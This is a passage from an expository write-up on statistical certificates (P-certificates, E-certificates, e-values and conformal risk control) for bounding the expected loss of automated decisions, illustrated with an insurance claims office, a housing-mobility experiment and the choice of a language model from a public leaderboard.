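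### Accepting when the limit is at or below the default cost

Suppose the office accepts a claim only when R ≤ C. Andrews and Chen prove that

total loss ≤ C + α(1 − C).

The excess over the default is E[Q(L − C)], the average of L − C with reviewed claims counted as zero. If an accepted claim's certificate holds, then L ≤ R ≤ C, and the claim adds nothing to the excess. If the certificate fails, L can be as high as 1, so the claim adds at most 1 − C. Failures have probability at most α, so the excess is at most α(1 − C). With C = 0.2, total loss is at most 0.24 when α = 0.05 and at most 0.208 when α = 0.01.

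The office can lower the excess further by accepting passing claims at random. If it accepts each passing claim with probability at most u, whatever the data, the same proof gives a bound of C + uα(1 − C). Tossing a fair coin for every passing claim would reduce the bound from 0.24 to 0.22. However, u is not the acceptance rate p. An office that accepts only 10% of its claims because few certificates pass cannot set u = 0.1, since that 10% may contain every failure.

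This bound is always above C, because it applies even to worthless certificates, so it can never show that automation is worthwhile. Suppose an analyst ignores the claims and reports R = 0 for a random 5% of them and R = 1 for the rest. This is a valid P-certificate, since only the 5% can fail. If the payouts are as bad as possible, the office accepts 5% of claims at a loss of 1 each and reviews the others at 0.2 each, for an average loss of 0.24 per claim. The bound therefore requires only a valid certificate, even if the analyst has no skill and doesn't share the office's aims.

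Andrews and Chen suggest a way to support the claim of validity when losses are monetary. Before anyone sees the data, the analyst offers to pay 1 whenever the loss exceeds its limit, in return for a premium of α. If the certificates are valid, the analyst does not lose money on average. The analyst with the random certificates could make the same offer, however, so it is evidence that the certificates are valid but not that they are useful.

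To find out whether certificates are useful, the office can look at how low they are. Andrews and Chen's other bound for the same rule is

total loss ≤ α + E[min(R, C)].

If every certificate held, the expected loss would be at most R on an accepted claim and exactly C on a reviewed one, so the average would be at most E[min(R, C)]. A failed certificate adds at most 1 to the loss, and certificates fail with probability at most α, so the total expected loss is at most E[min(R, C)] + α. Suppose α = 0.05, C = 0.2, and half of the certificates are 0.05 while the rest are above 0.2. The office can then guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.175, which is less than the loss of 0.2 from reviewing every claim. This second bound is below C whenever the margin C − R, averaged over all claims with reviewed ones counted as zero, is greater than α. In the example the average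 margin is 0.075. For the random certificates the second bound is 0.24, no better than the first.

### Failures can gather among the accepted claims

A total loss of at most 0.24 may sound close enough to 0.2, but the loss on the accepted claims can be much worse. For any threshold t, an accepted claim with a valid certificate loses at most t, and one with a failed certificate loses at most 1. All of the failures could be among the accepted claims, so the share of accepted claims with failed certificates may be as high as α/p. Hence

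loss per accepted case ≤ t + (1 − t) · min(1, α/p).

With t = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.28 if the office accepts half its claims and 0.6 if it accepts a tenth. If it accepts 5% or less, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

In practice, failures tend to be concentrated among low certificates, because these have the most room for error. A certificate of 1 can never fail, and one of 0.9 fails only if the loss is nearly the maximum. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, give an example from drug discovery. They predicted which of several thousand molecules were active against HIV, when only 3% were. Each molecule received a prediction set that was either "active" or the uninformative "active or inactive", and they selected the molecules whose set was "active". The sets were correct for 90% of all molecules, as guaranteed, but about 80% of the selected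 molecules were inactive. Even with 99% coverage, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive.

The uninformative sets could not be wrong, so every failure was among the selected molecules. In the terms used here, a selected molecule had R = 0, and a wrong selection had a loss of 1. With α = 0.1, roughly a tenth of the sets were informative, so α/p was close to 1. The loss per accepted case was about 0.8, not far below the maximum the bound allows.

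One remedy is to make the certificate hold among the accepted cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest calibrating only on selected cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) extends this to complicated selection rules by keeping the past cases that would have led to the same selection if they had been the new case. If at most a share α of accepted claims then fail, the loss per accepted case is at most α plus the average of the new limits, however few claims the office accepts. If some of the new limits exceed C and the office sends those claims to review, it makes a second selection, and the guarantee may not hold for the remaining claims.

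The problem also disappears if the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α for each claim given its features. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, prove that an action's worst expected loss is then its worst loss inside the prediction set, plus α times any amount by which its worst loss outside the set exceeds that. With losses of at most 1, this is at most R + α(1 − R). A claim with R = 0.2 has an expected loss of at most 0.24, however many others the office accepts. No useful method can provide such coverage for every combination of continuous features, for the reason given in the argument about single claims. Wang and Dobriban assume this coverage to derive their rule, but they apply the rule to sets that have the right coverage only on average.

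Their formula also shows that the action with the lowest certificate need not have the lowest expected loss. Suppose a repair has a worst loss of 0.10 inside the set and 1 outside it, while a replacement has worst losses of 0.12 and 0.30. The repair has the lower certificate, but with α = 0.05 its worst expected loss is 0.145, compared with 0.129 for the replacement. Minimising the worst loss within the set ignores losses in the other 5% of cases, which matters most when those losses can be catastrophic.

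### How far to lower the threshold

An office that wants to do no worse than reviewing everything needs a threshold below C. Total loss equals C + p(E[L | Q = 1] − C), so the bound per accepted case gives

total loss ≤ C + p(t − C) + α(1 − t).

The second term is a saving when t is below C, and the third is the cost of failures. The saving covers the cost when

C − t ≥ α(1 − C) / (p − α),

provided that p is greater than α. The table gives the highest threshold that satisfies this for C = 0.2.

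| Acceptance rate at the lowered threshold | Highest t with α = 0.05 | Highest t with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.192 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.184 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.172 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.111 |

With α = 0.05, an office that accepts half its claims has to lower its threshold to 0.111. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, no threshold works, because even accepted claims with R = 0 save too little to offset the possible failures. In general, the acceptance rate must be at least α/C. Lowering the threshold also reduces p, so the office has to check the inequality at the resulting acceptance rate. It may do better by choosing a smaller α. This raises the certificates, but at α = 0.01 an office that accepts a tenth of its claims can still use a threshold of 0.111.

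These thresholds are set for the worst case on every accepted claim. An office that knows the distribution of its certificates can instead use the bound with E[min(R, C)]. In the earlier example, where half of the certificates were 0.05, that bound was already below 0.2 with the threshold at C.

### When to accept above the default cost

Because certificates are deliberately conservative, an office may believe that a claim with R = 0.25 has an expected loss well below 0.2. Rejecting it could then waste money. If the office had enough audited claims to know the mean loss m(r) of claims with certificate r, it could recalibrate, as in the previous section, and accept whenever m(R) ≤ C. The problem is harder when the office has such beliefs but does not fully trust them.

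Andrews and Chen model this in their October 2026 version. The decision-maker minimises a weighted average of the expected total loss under their beliefs and, with weight ω, the worst expected total loss under any distribution consistent with the certificate's failure rate. The rule may use R but not the recommended action. Beliefs must be optimistic, meaning that m(r) never falls as r rises and first reaches C at some r_B > C.

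The optimal rule is then either never to accept or to combine certain and random acceptance:

- if R ≤ C, accept;
- if C < R < r_B, accept with probability min(1, b/(R − C)), for some allowance b ≥ 0;
- if R ≥ r_B, review.

The allowance b shrinks towards zero as ω grows. To see where the formula comes from, let q(r) be the probability that the office accepts a claim with certificate r. If the certificate is valid, the excess loss at level r can be as high as q(r)(r − C). The worst case depends only on the largest such product, so once the office risks an excess of b at one level, it can let the product reach b at every other level without raising the worst-case excess.

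Suppose the office believes the mean loss is half the certificate, so r_B = 0.4, and that certificates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With α = 0.05 and a weight of 0.1 on the worst case, the best allowance b is about 0.03. The office accepts every claim with R up to 0.23, 30% of those at 0.3 and 20% of those at 0.35, and reviews everything from 0.4 upwards. Its worst-case total loss rises from 0.24 to about 0.27. With a weight of 0.2, b falls to about 0.007 and the rule is almost the plain threshold at C. With a weight above about 0.43, the office should never accept.

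The result therefore depends on the decision-maker's preferences as well as the certificate. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, found the plain threshold optimal under different assumptions. The decision-maker minimised believed loss subject to a cap on the worst case, and had committed in advance to accept at some value of R. That commitment already reached the cap, so accepting anything above C would have exceeded it.

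### Certifying the best of several options

An analyst often picks the option with the best estimate, and the optimizer's curse makes that estimate too favourable. A certificate has to account for this selection. *Inference on winners* is the problem of setting valid limits on the true value of the selected option.

In the earlier example, each payout had a true expected loss of 0.25 and an estimate with a standard error of 0.06. For a single payout, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is a valid 95% limit. If the analyst takes the lowest of three independent estimates and adds the same amount, the limit is too low 14% of the time. With thirty estimates, it is too low 79% of the time.

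The simplest correction is to use limits that hold for all the options at once, and so for whichever one the analyst selects. With three independent estimates, each limit must be 2.12 standard errors from its estimate, and with thirty, 2.93. The office would accept the lowest of the three about 0.5% of the time, compared with 49% with the raw estimates. The Bonferroni correction divides α equally among the options and sets a separate limit for each. It is valid even if the analyst does not know how the errors depend on one another.

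Once the analyst has limits for every option, picking the option with the lowest estimated loss is no longer the best choice. Suppose option A has an estimated loss of 0.14 with a standard error of 0.04, and option B has 0.16 with a standard error of 0.01. The joint 95% limits are about 0.22 for A and 0.18 for B. If the analyst recommends A, the certificate is above C and the office pays for a review, whereas it would accept B with its certificate of 0.18. The lowest limit can never be higher than the limit for the option with the lowest estimate, whatever the data, so Andrews and Chen conclude that picking the lowest estimate and then applying limits of this kind is a dominated procedure.

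*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) developed the rule of choosing the option with the best joint confidence limit. It uses benefits instead of losses, so the analyst picks the policy with the highest lower limit and reports that limit. The paper also bounds the regret relative to the best available policy. If the analyst always picks the policy with the highest estimate, the bound grows with the largest standard error of any available policy. With a large enough penalty for imprecision, the bound depends only on the smallest standard error among the truly best policies, so one badly estimated option can do less harm.

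Most of the theory of policy choice analyzes regret and gives no certificate. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews this literature and notes that a bound on expected regret describes a research design's average performance over samples. The bound does not show how good the recommendation from the sample actually drawn will be. A certificate varies with the data, so a policymaker can see when the evidence is too weak to act on.

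Other methods keep the raw winner and seek a tighter limit for it. Conditional methods, for example, use the distribution of the winning estimate given that it won. They work well when one option is far ahead, but Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the resulting intervals can be very wide when several options are close. The hybrid method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey limits this width by starting from joint intervals for all the options. Locally simultaneous inference first finds the plausible winners and then sets joint limits for only those.

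Zrnic and Fithian's method, the *zoom correction*, allocates most of the allowed error to the strongest contenders. For each possible set of true values, it allows larger errors in options that are further behind the best, since such errors are unlikely to change the winner. It then keeps the sets that fit the data. If one option is far ahead, the resulting interval approaches the ordinary uncorrected one. The method also works when the errors depend on one another in unknown ways.

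### Where families must move before a gain is certain

Andrews and Chen's first application is a housing experiment, Creating Moves to Opportunity, which helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods with high upward mobility. The researchers who ran it recommended roughly the top third of census tracts by estimated mobility, but the estimates are noisy.

Two earlier analyses seemed to disagree about the selection. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey found that the recommended tracts had higher average mobility than the tracts where families with housing vouchers already lived. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues asked which of the 397 tracts in Seattle and King County were truly in the top third. At 95% confidence, they could not rule any tract out of the top third or the bottom third.

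Andrews and Chen show that the two analyses address different decision problems because they make different assumptions about where families go. If families spread evenly over the recommended tracts, only the average matters, and errors in individual tracts largely cancel. If every family could end up in the worst recommended tract, every recommended tract must be good. To cover the cases in between, Andrews and Chen assume that families spread over at least a share ρ of the recommended tracts, and that these may be the worst ones. The certificate is a lower limit on the average gain in mobility, in percentile ranks. The default is no programme, with a gain of zero, so the policymaker should adopt the recommendation only if the limit is above zero.

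If families start from where voucher holders with children lived in 2018, a gain in King County is certain at the 95% level only when ρ is at least 0.45. If they spread evenly over all recommended tracts, the gain is at least 4.0 percentile ranks. In the experiment, families moved to 46 of 132 tracts, a share of about 0.35, and at that spread the certificate is slightly negative. In the least favourable case for starting tracts, where families leave the best of the tracts that were not recommended, ρ must be at least 0.8 for a gain to be certain at the same level.

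The certificate assumes that families went to the worst 35% of the recommended tracts, and any less extreme pattern would give a better result, so a negative certificate does not mean that the programme failed. King County was also a relatively hard case. For most of the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States, Andrews and Chen could certify a gain at lower values of ρ.

They also tried selecting tracts with a penalty for imprecise estimates. With observed starting points and ρ = 0.1, the penalty raised the median certificate across the 50 zones from −1.6 to 1.1 percentile ranks. At ρ = 0.5, it lowered the median slightly, from 4.5 to 4.0. The penalty seems to help most when families may concentrate in a few tracts, because a single bad estimate then matters more.

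### Choosing among 394 language models

In the second application, a service must choose a language model to answer its users' queries. Arena, a public leaderboard, scores models on how often users prefer their answers in pairwise comparisons. On August 24, 2026, it listed 394 models, 218 of them non-proprietary. Andrews and Chen treated each score as a normally distributed estimate with its published standard error, and assumed errors were independent across models. They used several of the methods above to find a 95% lower limit on the true score of the selected model.

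When only the score mattered, the methods barely differed. They all selected Claude Fable from the full set of models and Kimi K3 from the non-proprietary ones. In each group, every limit was above the estimated score of the fifth-ranked model. The limits for each choice were within 4 points of one another, about the gap between Claude Fable and the runner-up. The conditional and hybrid methods gave the best limits for Claude Fable, which was clearly ahead. They seemed to do less well for Kimi K3, whose estimated score was close to GLM 5.3's.

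The best certificate for splitting queries among models was about 10 points lower than for a single model. Splitting could in principle reduce the uncertainty, because errors partly cancel, but the analyst then needs limits that hold for every possible mixture of 394 models.

Prices made the choice less obvious. Andrews and Chen used a month of market shares from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, to estimate that users would pay $9.24 per million tokens for 100 points of quality (95% interval $5.63 to $14.53). They used this rate to convert each model's price into points, subtracted the result from its score, and repeated this with half and double the weight on price. Among all 160 models with matching prices, every method selected Gemini 3.7 Flash at all three weights.

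At the estimated price weight, the methods disagreed about which non-proprietary model to select. GLM 5.3 had the highest price-adjusted score, but its standard error was much larger than that of the runner-up, Mimo 2.5. Methods that certify the model with the highest score reported a limit for GLM 5.3. Choosing the highest joint limit selected Mimo 2.5, with a better certified limit than any method could give for GLM 5.3. Every method selected GLM 5.3 when the price weight was halved and the cheaper Mimo 2.5 when it was doubled.

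## Bounding the loss when losses have no ceiling

The bounds on P-certificates assume that no loss exceeds 1, but the loss from some mistakes has no obvious limit. If the claims office settles an injury claim as minor and the injury turns out to be serious, a lawsuit could cost many times the original claim. A P-certificate limits how often the loss exceeds R, but not by how much. If the largest possible loss is M instead of 1, the bound C + α(1 − C) becomes C + α(M − C). With C = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this is 0.24 for M = 1, 0.69 for M = 10 and 5.19 for M = 100. Lowering α reduces the bound for any given M, but if the loss has no maximum, the bound is infinite for every α above zero.

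To bound the expected loss in such cases, the office needs a certificate that allows large overshoots only when they are rare enough, and e-values provide one.

### E-values as bets

An e-value E is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Andrews and Chen interpret it as the payoff of a bet in which someone who doubts the hypothesis pays £1 and receives £E once the data are in. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payoff is evidence against the hypothesis.

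Suppose an injury is either minor or serious, and the office orders a scan. The scan is clear for 98% of minor injuries and 2% of serious ones. A £1 bet against "serious" can pay the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the scan result if the injury is minor divided by its probability if the injury is serious. The bet pays 0.98/0.02 = £49 if the scan is clear and 0.02/0.98, or about 2p, if it is suspicious. If the injury is serious, the average payoff is 0.02 × 49 + 0.98 × (0.02/0.98) = £1, so the price is fair.

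If the hypothesis is true, an e-value reaches 20 at most 5% of the time by Markov's inequality, so a test that rejects at E ≥ 20 is valid at the 5% level. According to *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025), statisticians have used such quantities for most of a century, but the name is only about five years old.

### The E-certificate

Andrews and Chen call R an *E-certificate* if

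E[L/R] ≤ 1

in every state of the world that the analyst considers possible, with 0/0 counted as 0. The loss can be ten times R, but at most 10% of the time. Small overshoots can be far more common. A loss 1% above R in 99% of cases, and zero in the rest, satisfies the definition. The simplest E-certificate is a constant: if the expected loss is at most 0.1 in every state, the analyst can report R = 0.1 for every claim.

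When R ≤ t, the ratio t/R is at least 1, so the indicator 1(R ≤ t) never exceeds t/R. Hence

E[L · 1(R ≤ t)] ≤ E[L · t/R] = t · E[L/R] ≤ t.

The accepted loss per case seen is therefore at most t, however large a single loss can be. Dividing by the acceptance rate bounds the loss per accepted case by t/p. For total loss, the office adds (1 − p)C for the reviewed claims. With the threshold at t = C,

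total loss ≤ C + (1 − p)C = (2 − p)C ≤ 2C.

With C = 0.2, the total is at most 0.3 if the office accepts half its claims and 0.38 if it accepts a tenth. The corresponding bounds per accepted case are 0.4 and 2.

These figures cannot be improved without further information. Suppose an analyst reports R = 0.2 for a random tenth of claims and an enormous R for the rest. If the accepted payouts lose 2 on average, the accepted claims have an average ratio of 10. They make up a tenth of all claims, so the overall average ratio is about 1. Total loss is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38.

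An office that wants to do no worse than reviewing everything can lower its threshold to t = pC, where p is the acceptance rate at the lowered threshold. It needs t = 0.1 if it still accepts half its claims, and t = 0.02 if it accepts a tenth. Unlike with P-certificates, having many certificates well below the threshold does not improve the bound. If half the accepted claims have R = 0.02 and half have R = 0.2, the second group could account for the whole average ratio, so the accepted loss per case seen could still be 0.2.

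### Computing certificates with the E-posterior

To compute an E-certificate, the analyst first finds an e-value E(θ) against each possible value θ of the unknown quantity. Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, calls the reciprocal 1/E(θ) the *E-posterior*. It is low for values that the data make implausible. The certificate for an action is its largest loss after weighting by the E-posterior:

R = max over θ of L(θ)/E(θ).

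This maximum includes the true value of θ, so R is at least the true loss L divided by the e-value against the truth. L/R is therefore at most that e-value, whose expected value is at most 1. The analyst then proposes the action with the lowest R.

In the scan example, suppose the loss from a low settlement is 0 if the injury is minor and 5 if it is serious. The loss from a high settlement is 0.5 if the injury is minor and 0 if it is serious. After a clear scan, the e-value is 49 against "serious" and 1/49 against "minor". The low settlement has R = 5/49, or about 0.10, and the high settlement has R = 0.5 × 49 = 24.5. The analyst proposes the low settlement, and the office accepts because 0.10 is below 0.2. If the injury is serious, the loss is 49 times the certificate. But only 2% of serious injuries have a clear scan, so the expected loss for a serious injury is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.

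A P-certificate for the same claim would be zero, because a clear scan excludes "serious" from the 95% confidence set and the low settlement loses nothing if the injury is minor. If a lawsuit could cost 5,000 instead of 5, the P-certificate would still be zero, and the office would accept an expected loss of 100 on serious injuries. The E-certificate for the low settlement would rise to about 102, so the office would send the claim to review.

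Andrews and Chen prove that for any E-certificate, one computed this way is at least as good, much as confidence sets suffice for P-certificates. The result does not determine which e-values to use. A poor choice makes the certificates loose but still valid, whereas a Bayesian analyst with a poor prior can report an expected loss that is wrong.

The looseness can be modest. The usual estimate of the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, based on n observations, has an expected squared error of 1/n. Grünwald found e-values that give a certificate of about 1.45/n if n is known in advance. Another natural choice, based on a normal prior, gives a bound that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

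The e-values in the scan example come from known probabilities for each result. An office that doesn't know these probabilities can build e-values from its calibration set.

### Lowering the bound on total loss

E-values below 1 inflate losses. After a clear scan, for example, the high settlement had a certificate of 24.5 even though its loss can never exceed 0.5. Andrews and Chen avoid this by replacing E with γE + 1, for some γ > 0 fixed before seeing the data. The new statistic is never below 1, so no certificate exceeds the action's worst possible loss.

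The expected value of γE + 1 is at most 1 + γ. An accepted claim loses (L/R) × R, which is at most (γE + 1)C, and a reviewed claim costs C, which is no more than that either. Averaging over all claims gives

total loss ≤ (1 + γ)C.

When γ is small, the bound is close to the cost of reviewing everything, but strong evidence lowers the certificates much less than when γ is larger. The table shows this effect for a claim with a clear scan and C = 0.2.

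| Statistic used | Bound on total loss | Lowest certificate after a clear scan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.40 | 0.102 | Accept |
| E + 1 | 0.40 | 0.100 | Accept |
| 0.5E + 1 | 0.30 | 0.196 | Accept |
| 0.1E + 1 | 0.22 | 0.499 | Review |

The low settlement passes only if the e-value against "serious" is at least 24/γ, which is 48 for γ = 0.5 and 240 for γ = 0.1. A clear scan gives an e-value of 49, enough for the first but not the second. In the last row, the high settlement has the lowest certificate, but even that exceeds the threshold.

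Using E + 1 instead of E never raises a certificate and leaves the bound on total loss at 2C. However, the modified certificates only satisfy E[L/R] ≤ 1 + γ, so the accepted loss per case seen can be as high as (1 + γ)t. An office with a fixed budget for automated errors therefore has to set a lower threshold.

Grünwald had already proposed averaging each e-value with the constant 1, which is equivalent to using E + 1 and doubling the certificate. For the normal-prior e-values above, this improves the bound from order 1/√n to order (log n)/n.

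### Choosing the stakes after seeing the data

The e-values in the E-posterior do not depend on the loss function. For any loss function, L/R is at most the e-value against the truth, so the inequality holds for all of them at once. The office can therefore use the data to choose its loss function.

Grünwald gives the example of a vaccine trial. Policy makers originally planned to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the vaccine worked. The evidence turns out to be stronger than expected and the virus spreads faster, so they consider vaccinating every adult. This changes the stakes, which Grünwald models by multiplying every loss by a factor B. If B × R is at most some limit ℓ, then

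E[BL] ≤ ℓ · E[L/R] ≤ ℓ.

A certificate half as large therefore allows stakes twice as high. But ℓ must be fixed in advance, and B × R ≤ ℓ must hold for every dataset that could have occurred, not just the observed one. Grünwald calls this guarantee *quasi-conditional* because the stakes depend on the data, but the expected loss is still an average over all possible data.

A 95% confidence set keeps part of this flexibility. The worst-case loss over the set is a valid P-certificate for any loss function, including one chosen later. But if the office raises the stakes whenever the evidence looks strong, the 5% of failures may occur when the stakes are highest. The office also has to fix the 95% level in advance.

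Changing the level after seeing the data is a common mistake with *p-values*. A p-value is the smallest significance level at which a test would reject the hypothesis. Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, considers an analyst who claims a rejection at the 1% level if p ≤ 0.01, and otherwise tests at the 5% level. Suppose a false rejection at level α incurs a loss of 1/α, so that any level fixed in advance has an expected loss of 1 when the hypothesis is true. This analyst's expected loss is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8. An analyst who claims rejection at level p, whatever p is, has an infinite expected loss. Koning proves that using p as its own level keeps the expected loss at or below 1 if and only if 1/p is an e-value.

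The same problem arises with losses fixed in advance if there are several actions. In an example from Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, three increasingly drastic actions lose 20, 100 and 500 if the hypothesis is true, and the expected loss should be at most 1. A natural rule takes the most drastic action for which p times the loss is at most 1. It takes the first action for p between 0.01 and 0.05, the second between 0.002 and 0.01, and the third below 0.002. Its expected loss is

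0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6.

Each action would meet the limit if it were the only one available, but when all of them are available the expected loss exceeds the limit, and it can grow without bound as more actions are added. An e-value rule takes the most drastic action whose loss is at most the e-value E. The loss then never exceeds E, and E has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected loss is also at most 1.

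*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether another method could do better than e-values for accept-or-reject decisions between two fully specified hypotheses. The expected loss from false rejections must stay within a limit, however the stakes depend on the data. A test that meets this requirement is *admissible* if no other such test has an expected loss from missed discoveries that is never higher and sometimes lower. The paper proves that every admissible test must be based on an e-value. If there is only one possible loss function, fixed in advance, the result reduces to the classical theory of Neyman and Pearson.

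If the stakes can depend on the data in any way, then under mild conditions every test whose worst-case expected loss equals the limit is admissible, so the theory does not single out one e-value.

In one example, an investor decides how much to put into a new drug after seeing a trial. If the investor stakes at most E units, the expected amount lost on an ineffective drug is at most one unit. This guarantee limits the expected loss but not the probability of a mistake. With E = 40, the investor may stake 40 units and lose them all.

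This flexibility also reduces a test's power. Koning compares two tests of whether a normal variable with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean 1. At the 5% level, the classical test rejects when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 3.14. If the analyst uses the same ratio as an e-value, it must reach 20 before the test rejects. An office that knows its loss function and its level in advance may be better off with the classical test.

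### Comparing the two certificates

When losses are between 0 and 1, both kinds of certificate give a finite bound on total loss. The E-certificate's bound of 2C is lower than C + α(1 − C) only if

C < α/(1 + α),

which is about 0.048 for α = 0.05. At C = 0.01, the bounds are 0.02 for an E-certificate and about 0.06 for a P-certificate. At C = 0.2, they are 0.40 and 0.24. With the modified statistic, the condition becomes C < α/(γ + α), or one third for γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. At C = 0.2 the modified bound is 0.22, slightly below the P-certificate's 0.24, but fewer claims may pass.

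Andrews and Chen computed both kinds of certificate for their choice among language models. Because ratings on the Arena leaderboard have no upper limit, they used regret as the loss, which is how far the selected model's true rating falls below the best model's. For each possible set of true ratings, they built an e-value by betting that some other model was actually better than the one rated highest in that set. They combined these bets by taking the largest payoff and rescaling it to have an expected value of 1.

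The table gives their results in rating points. Its last column multiplies each E-certificate by 20.

| Weight on price | Models | Selected | 95% P-certificate | E-certificate | 20 × E-certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 394 | Claude Fable | 20.45 | 7.29 | 145.8 |
| None | 218 non-proprietary | Kimi K3 | 27.26 | 14.01 | 280.2 |
| Half the estimate | All 160 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 22.58 | 7.26 | 145.2 |
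| Half the estimate | 87 non-proprietary | GLM 5.3 | 13.81 | 3.66 | 73.2 |
| Estimated | All 160 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15.00 | 1.17 | 23.4 |
| Estimated | 87 non-proprietary | GLM 5.3 | 22.50 | 13.73 | 274.6 |
| Double the estimate | All 160 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7.91 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| Double the estimate | 87 non-proprietary | Mimo 2.5 | 17.06 | 6.24 | 124.8 |

The E-certificate is lower in every row, but the two certificates have different guarantees. The P-certificate for Claude Fable comes from a method whose limits are too low at most 5% of the time. The E-certificate of 7.29 comes from a method that only keeps the average ratio of regret to certificate at or below 1, so regret could exceed its certificate most of the time.

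To compare the two certificates directly, one can convert the E-certificate into a P-certificate. By Markov's inequality, the loss reaches 20R at most 5% of the time, so 20R is a valid 95% limit. For Claude Fable this is 145.8 points, about seven times the P-certificate. The converted limit is also higher than the P-certificate in six of the other seven rows. The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash with double the weight on price, where the converted limit is about 2.2 points and the P-certificate is 7.91. Gemini was far ahead of its rivals there, so the e-values against another model being best were probably very large.

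The P-certificates cannot be converted into bounds on expected regret. Regret has no ceiling here, so expected regret could be arbitrarily large even with a 95% limit of 20.45 points.

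## Setting the threshold from past cases to keep expected loss within a budget

The scan example used known probabilities, but an office usually has only a risk score of uncertain quality and a set of audited claims. These are enough to keep the accepted loss per case seen within a budget β, even if the score is uncalibrated or useless. With a useless score, however, the office will accept few claims.

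### The threshold rule

Suppose the office has n past claims with known losses between 0 and 1, and used none of them to build the score. It then takes three steps:

1. Sort the past claims by risk score, lowest first.
2. Add up their losses in that order.
3. Accept a new claim if

(1 + summed loss of past claims that score no higher) / (n + 1) ≤ β.

The 1 stands for the loss on the new claim. The office does not know this loss, so it assumes the worst.

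With n = 999 and β = 0.02, a new claim is accepted if the total loss of past claims that score no higher is at most 19. The office can find the score at which the running total first exceeds 19 and use it as the threshold for every new claim, so it only has to do this calculation once. If 40% of claims score below the threshold, the loss per accepted claim is about 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05.

The rule is a case of conformal risk control. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a system with adjustable caution and a loss that never rises as caution increases. If no loss exceeds B, they choose the least cautious setting at which (B + summed calibration loss)/(n + 1) is at most β. The accepted loss per case seen meets the condition on loss because lowering the threshold can only change a claim's contribution from L to 0. Bai and Jin derived the same rule from e-values and showed that the two derivations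 lead to identical decisions.

### Why exchangeability is enough

Suppose we sort the new claim and the 999 old ones by score. If the claims are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be at any place in the list. The expected accepted loss is therefore an average over 1,000 possibilities, each with a different claim as the new one and the other 999 as the calibration set.

In each case, the new claim passes if the claims before it in the list have a total loss of at most 19. The claims that pass are therefore all those up to and including the one that takes the running total above 19. The claims before that one have a total loss of at most 19, and it adds at most 1, so the accepted losses sum to at most 20. Dividing by 1,000 gives at most 0.02, which is the budget. Claims with tied scores count each other's losses, which only makes the rule stricter.

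By the same argument, little of the budget goes unused. If there are no ties and the 1,000 claims always have a summed loss above 19, the accepted losses sum to more than 19, so the expected accepted loss is between 0.019 and 0.02. For other losses that fall as the threshold becomes more cautious, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss falls short of the budget by at most 2B/(n + 1) if the draws are independent and the losses satisfy a continuity condition. They also show that this bound cannot be improved in general.

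This is a guarantee on average, so an unlucky calibration set can still yield a threshold whose expected loss exceeds the budget.

### What a poor score costs

The proof uses the score only to rank claims. The guarantee holds even if the ranking is bad, but a bad ranking uses up the budget sooner. Suppose the average loss over all claims is 0.15, at least 2% of claims have a loss of 1, and C = 0.2. The table compares three scores under the budget of 0.02.

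| Score | Acceptance rate | Loss per accepted case | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Worst claims first | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

All three meet the budget, but in the last row the office would do better to review everything.

### How many past claims the rule needs

Even if the past claims below a new one had no losses at all, the left side of the rule would be 1/(n + 1). The office can accept nothing unless this is at most β, so it needs

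n ≥ 1/β − 1.

A budget of 0.02 needs at least 49 past claims, and a budget of 0.001 needs at least 999. With a budget of 0.02 and 49 past claims, the summed loss has to be zero, so the office accepts only claims that score below the lowest-scoring past claim with any loss. The assumed loss of 1 takes up a twentieth of that budget if there are 999 past claims.

If losses can be as high as B, the minimum number of past claims becomes B/β − 1, which is 499 for B = 10 and β = 0.02. If losses have no upper limit, no number of past claims is enough.

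### Why the loss per accepted case is harder to bound

To keep the loss per accepted case within a target, the obvious approach is to take the highest threshold at which the accepted past claims meet it. Suppose five past claims, in order of score, have losses of 0, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.6. As the threshold rises past each one, the two measures behave differently:

| Past claims accepted | Summed loss | Average loss |
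|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The average can rise or fall as the office accepts more claims, because each one also increases the number it divides by. With a target of 0.1, the office could accept one, three or four of these claims, but not two.

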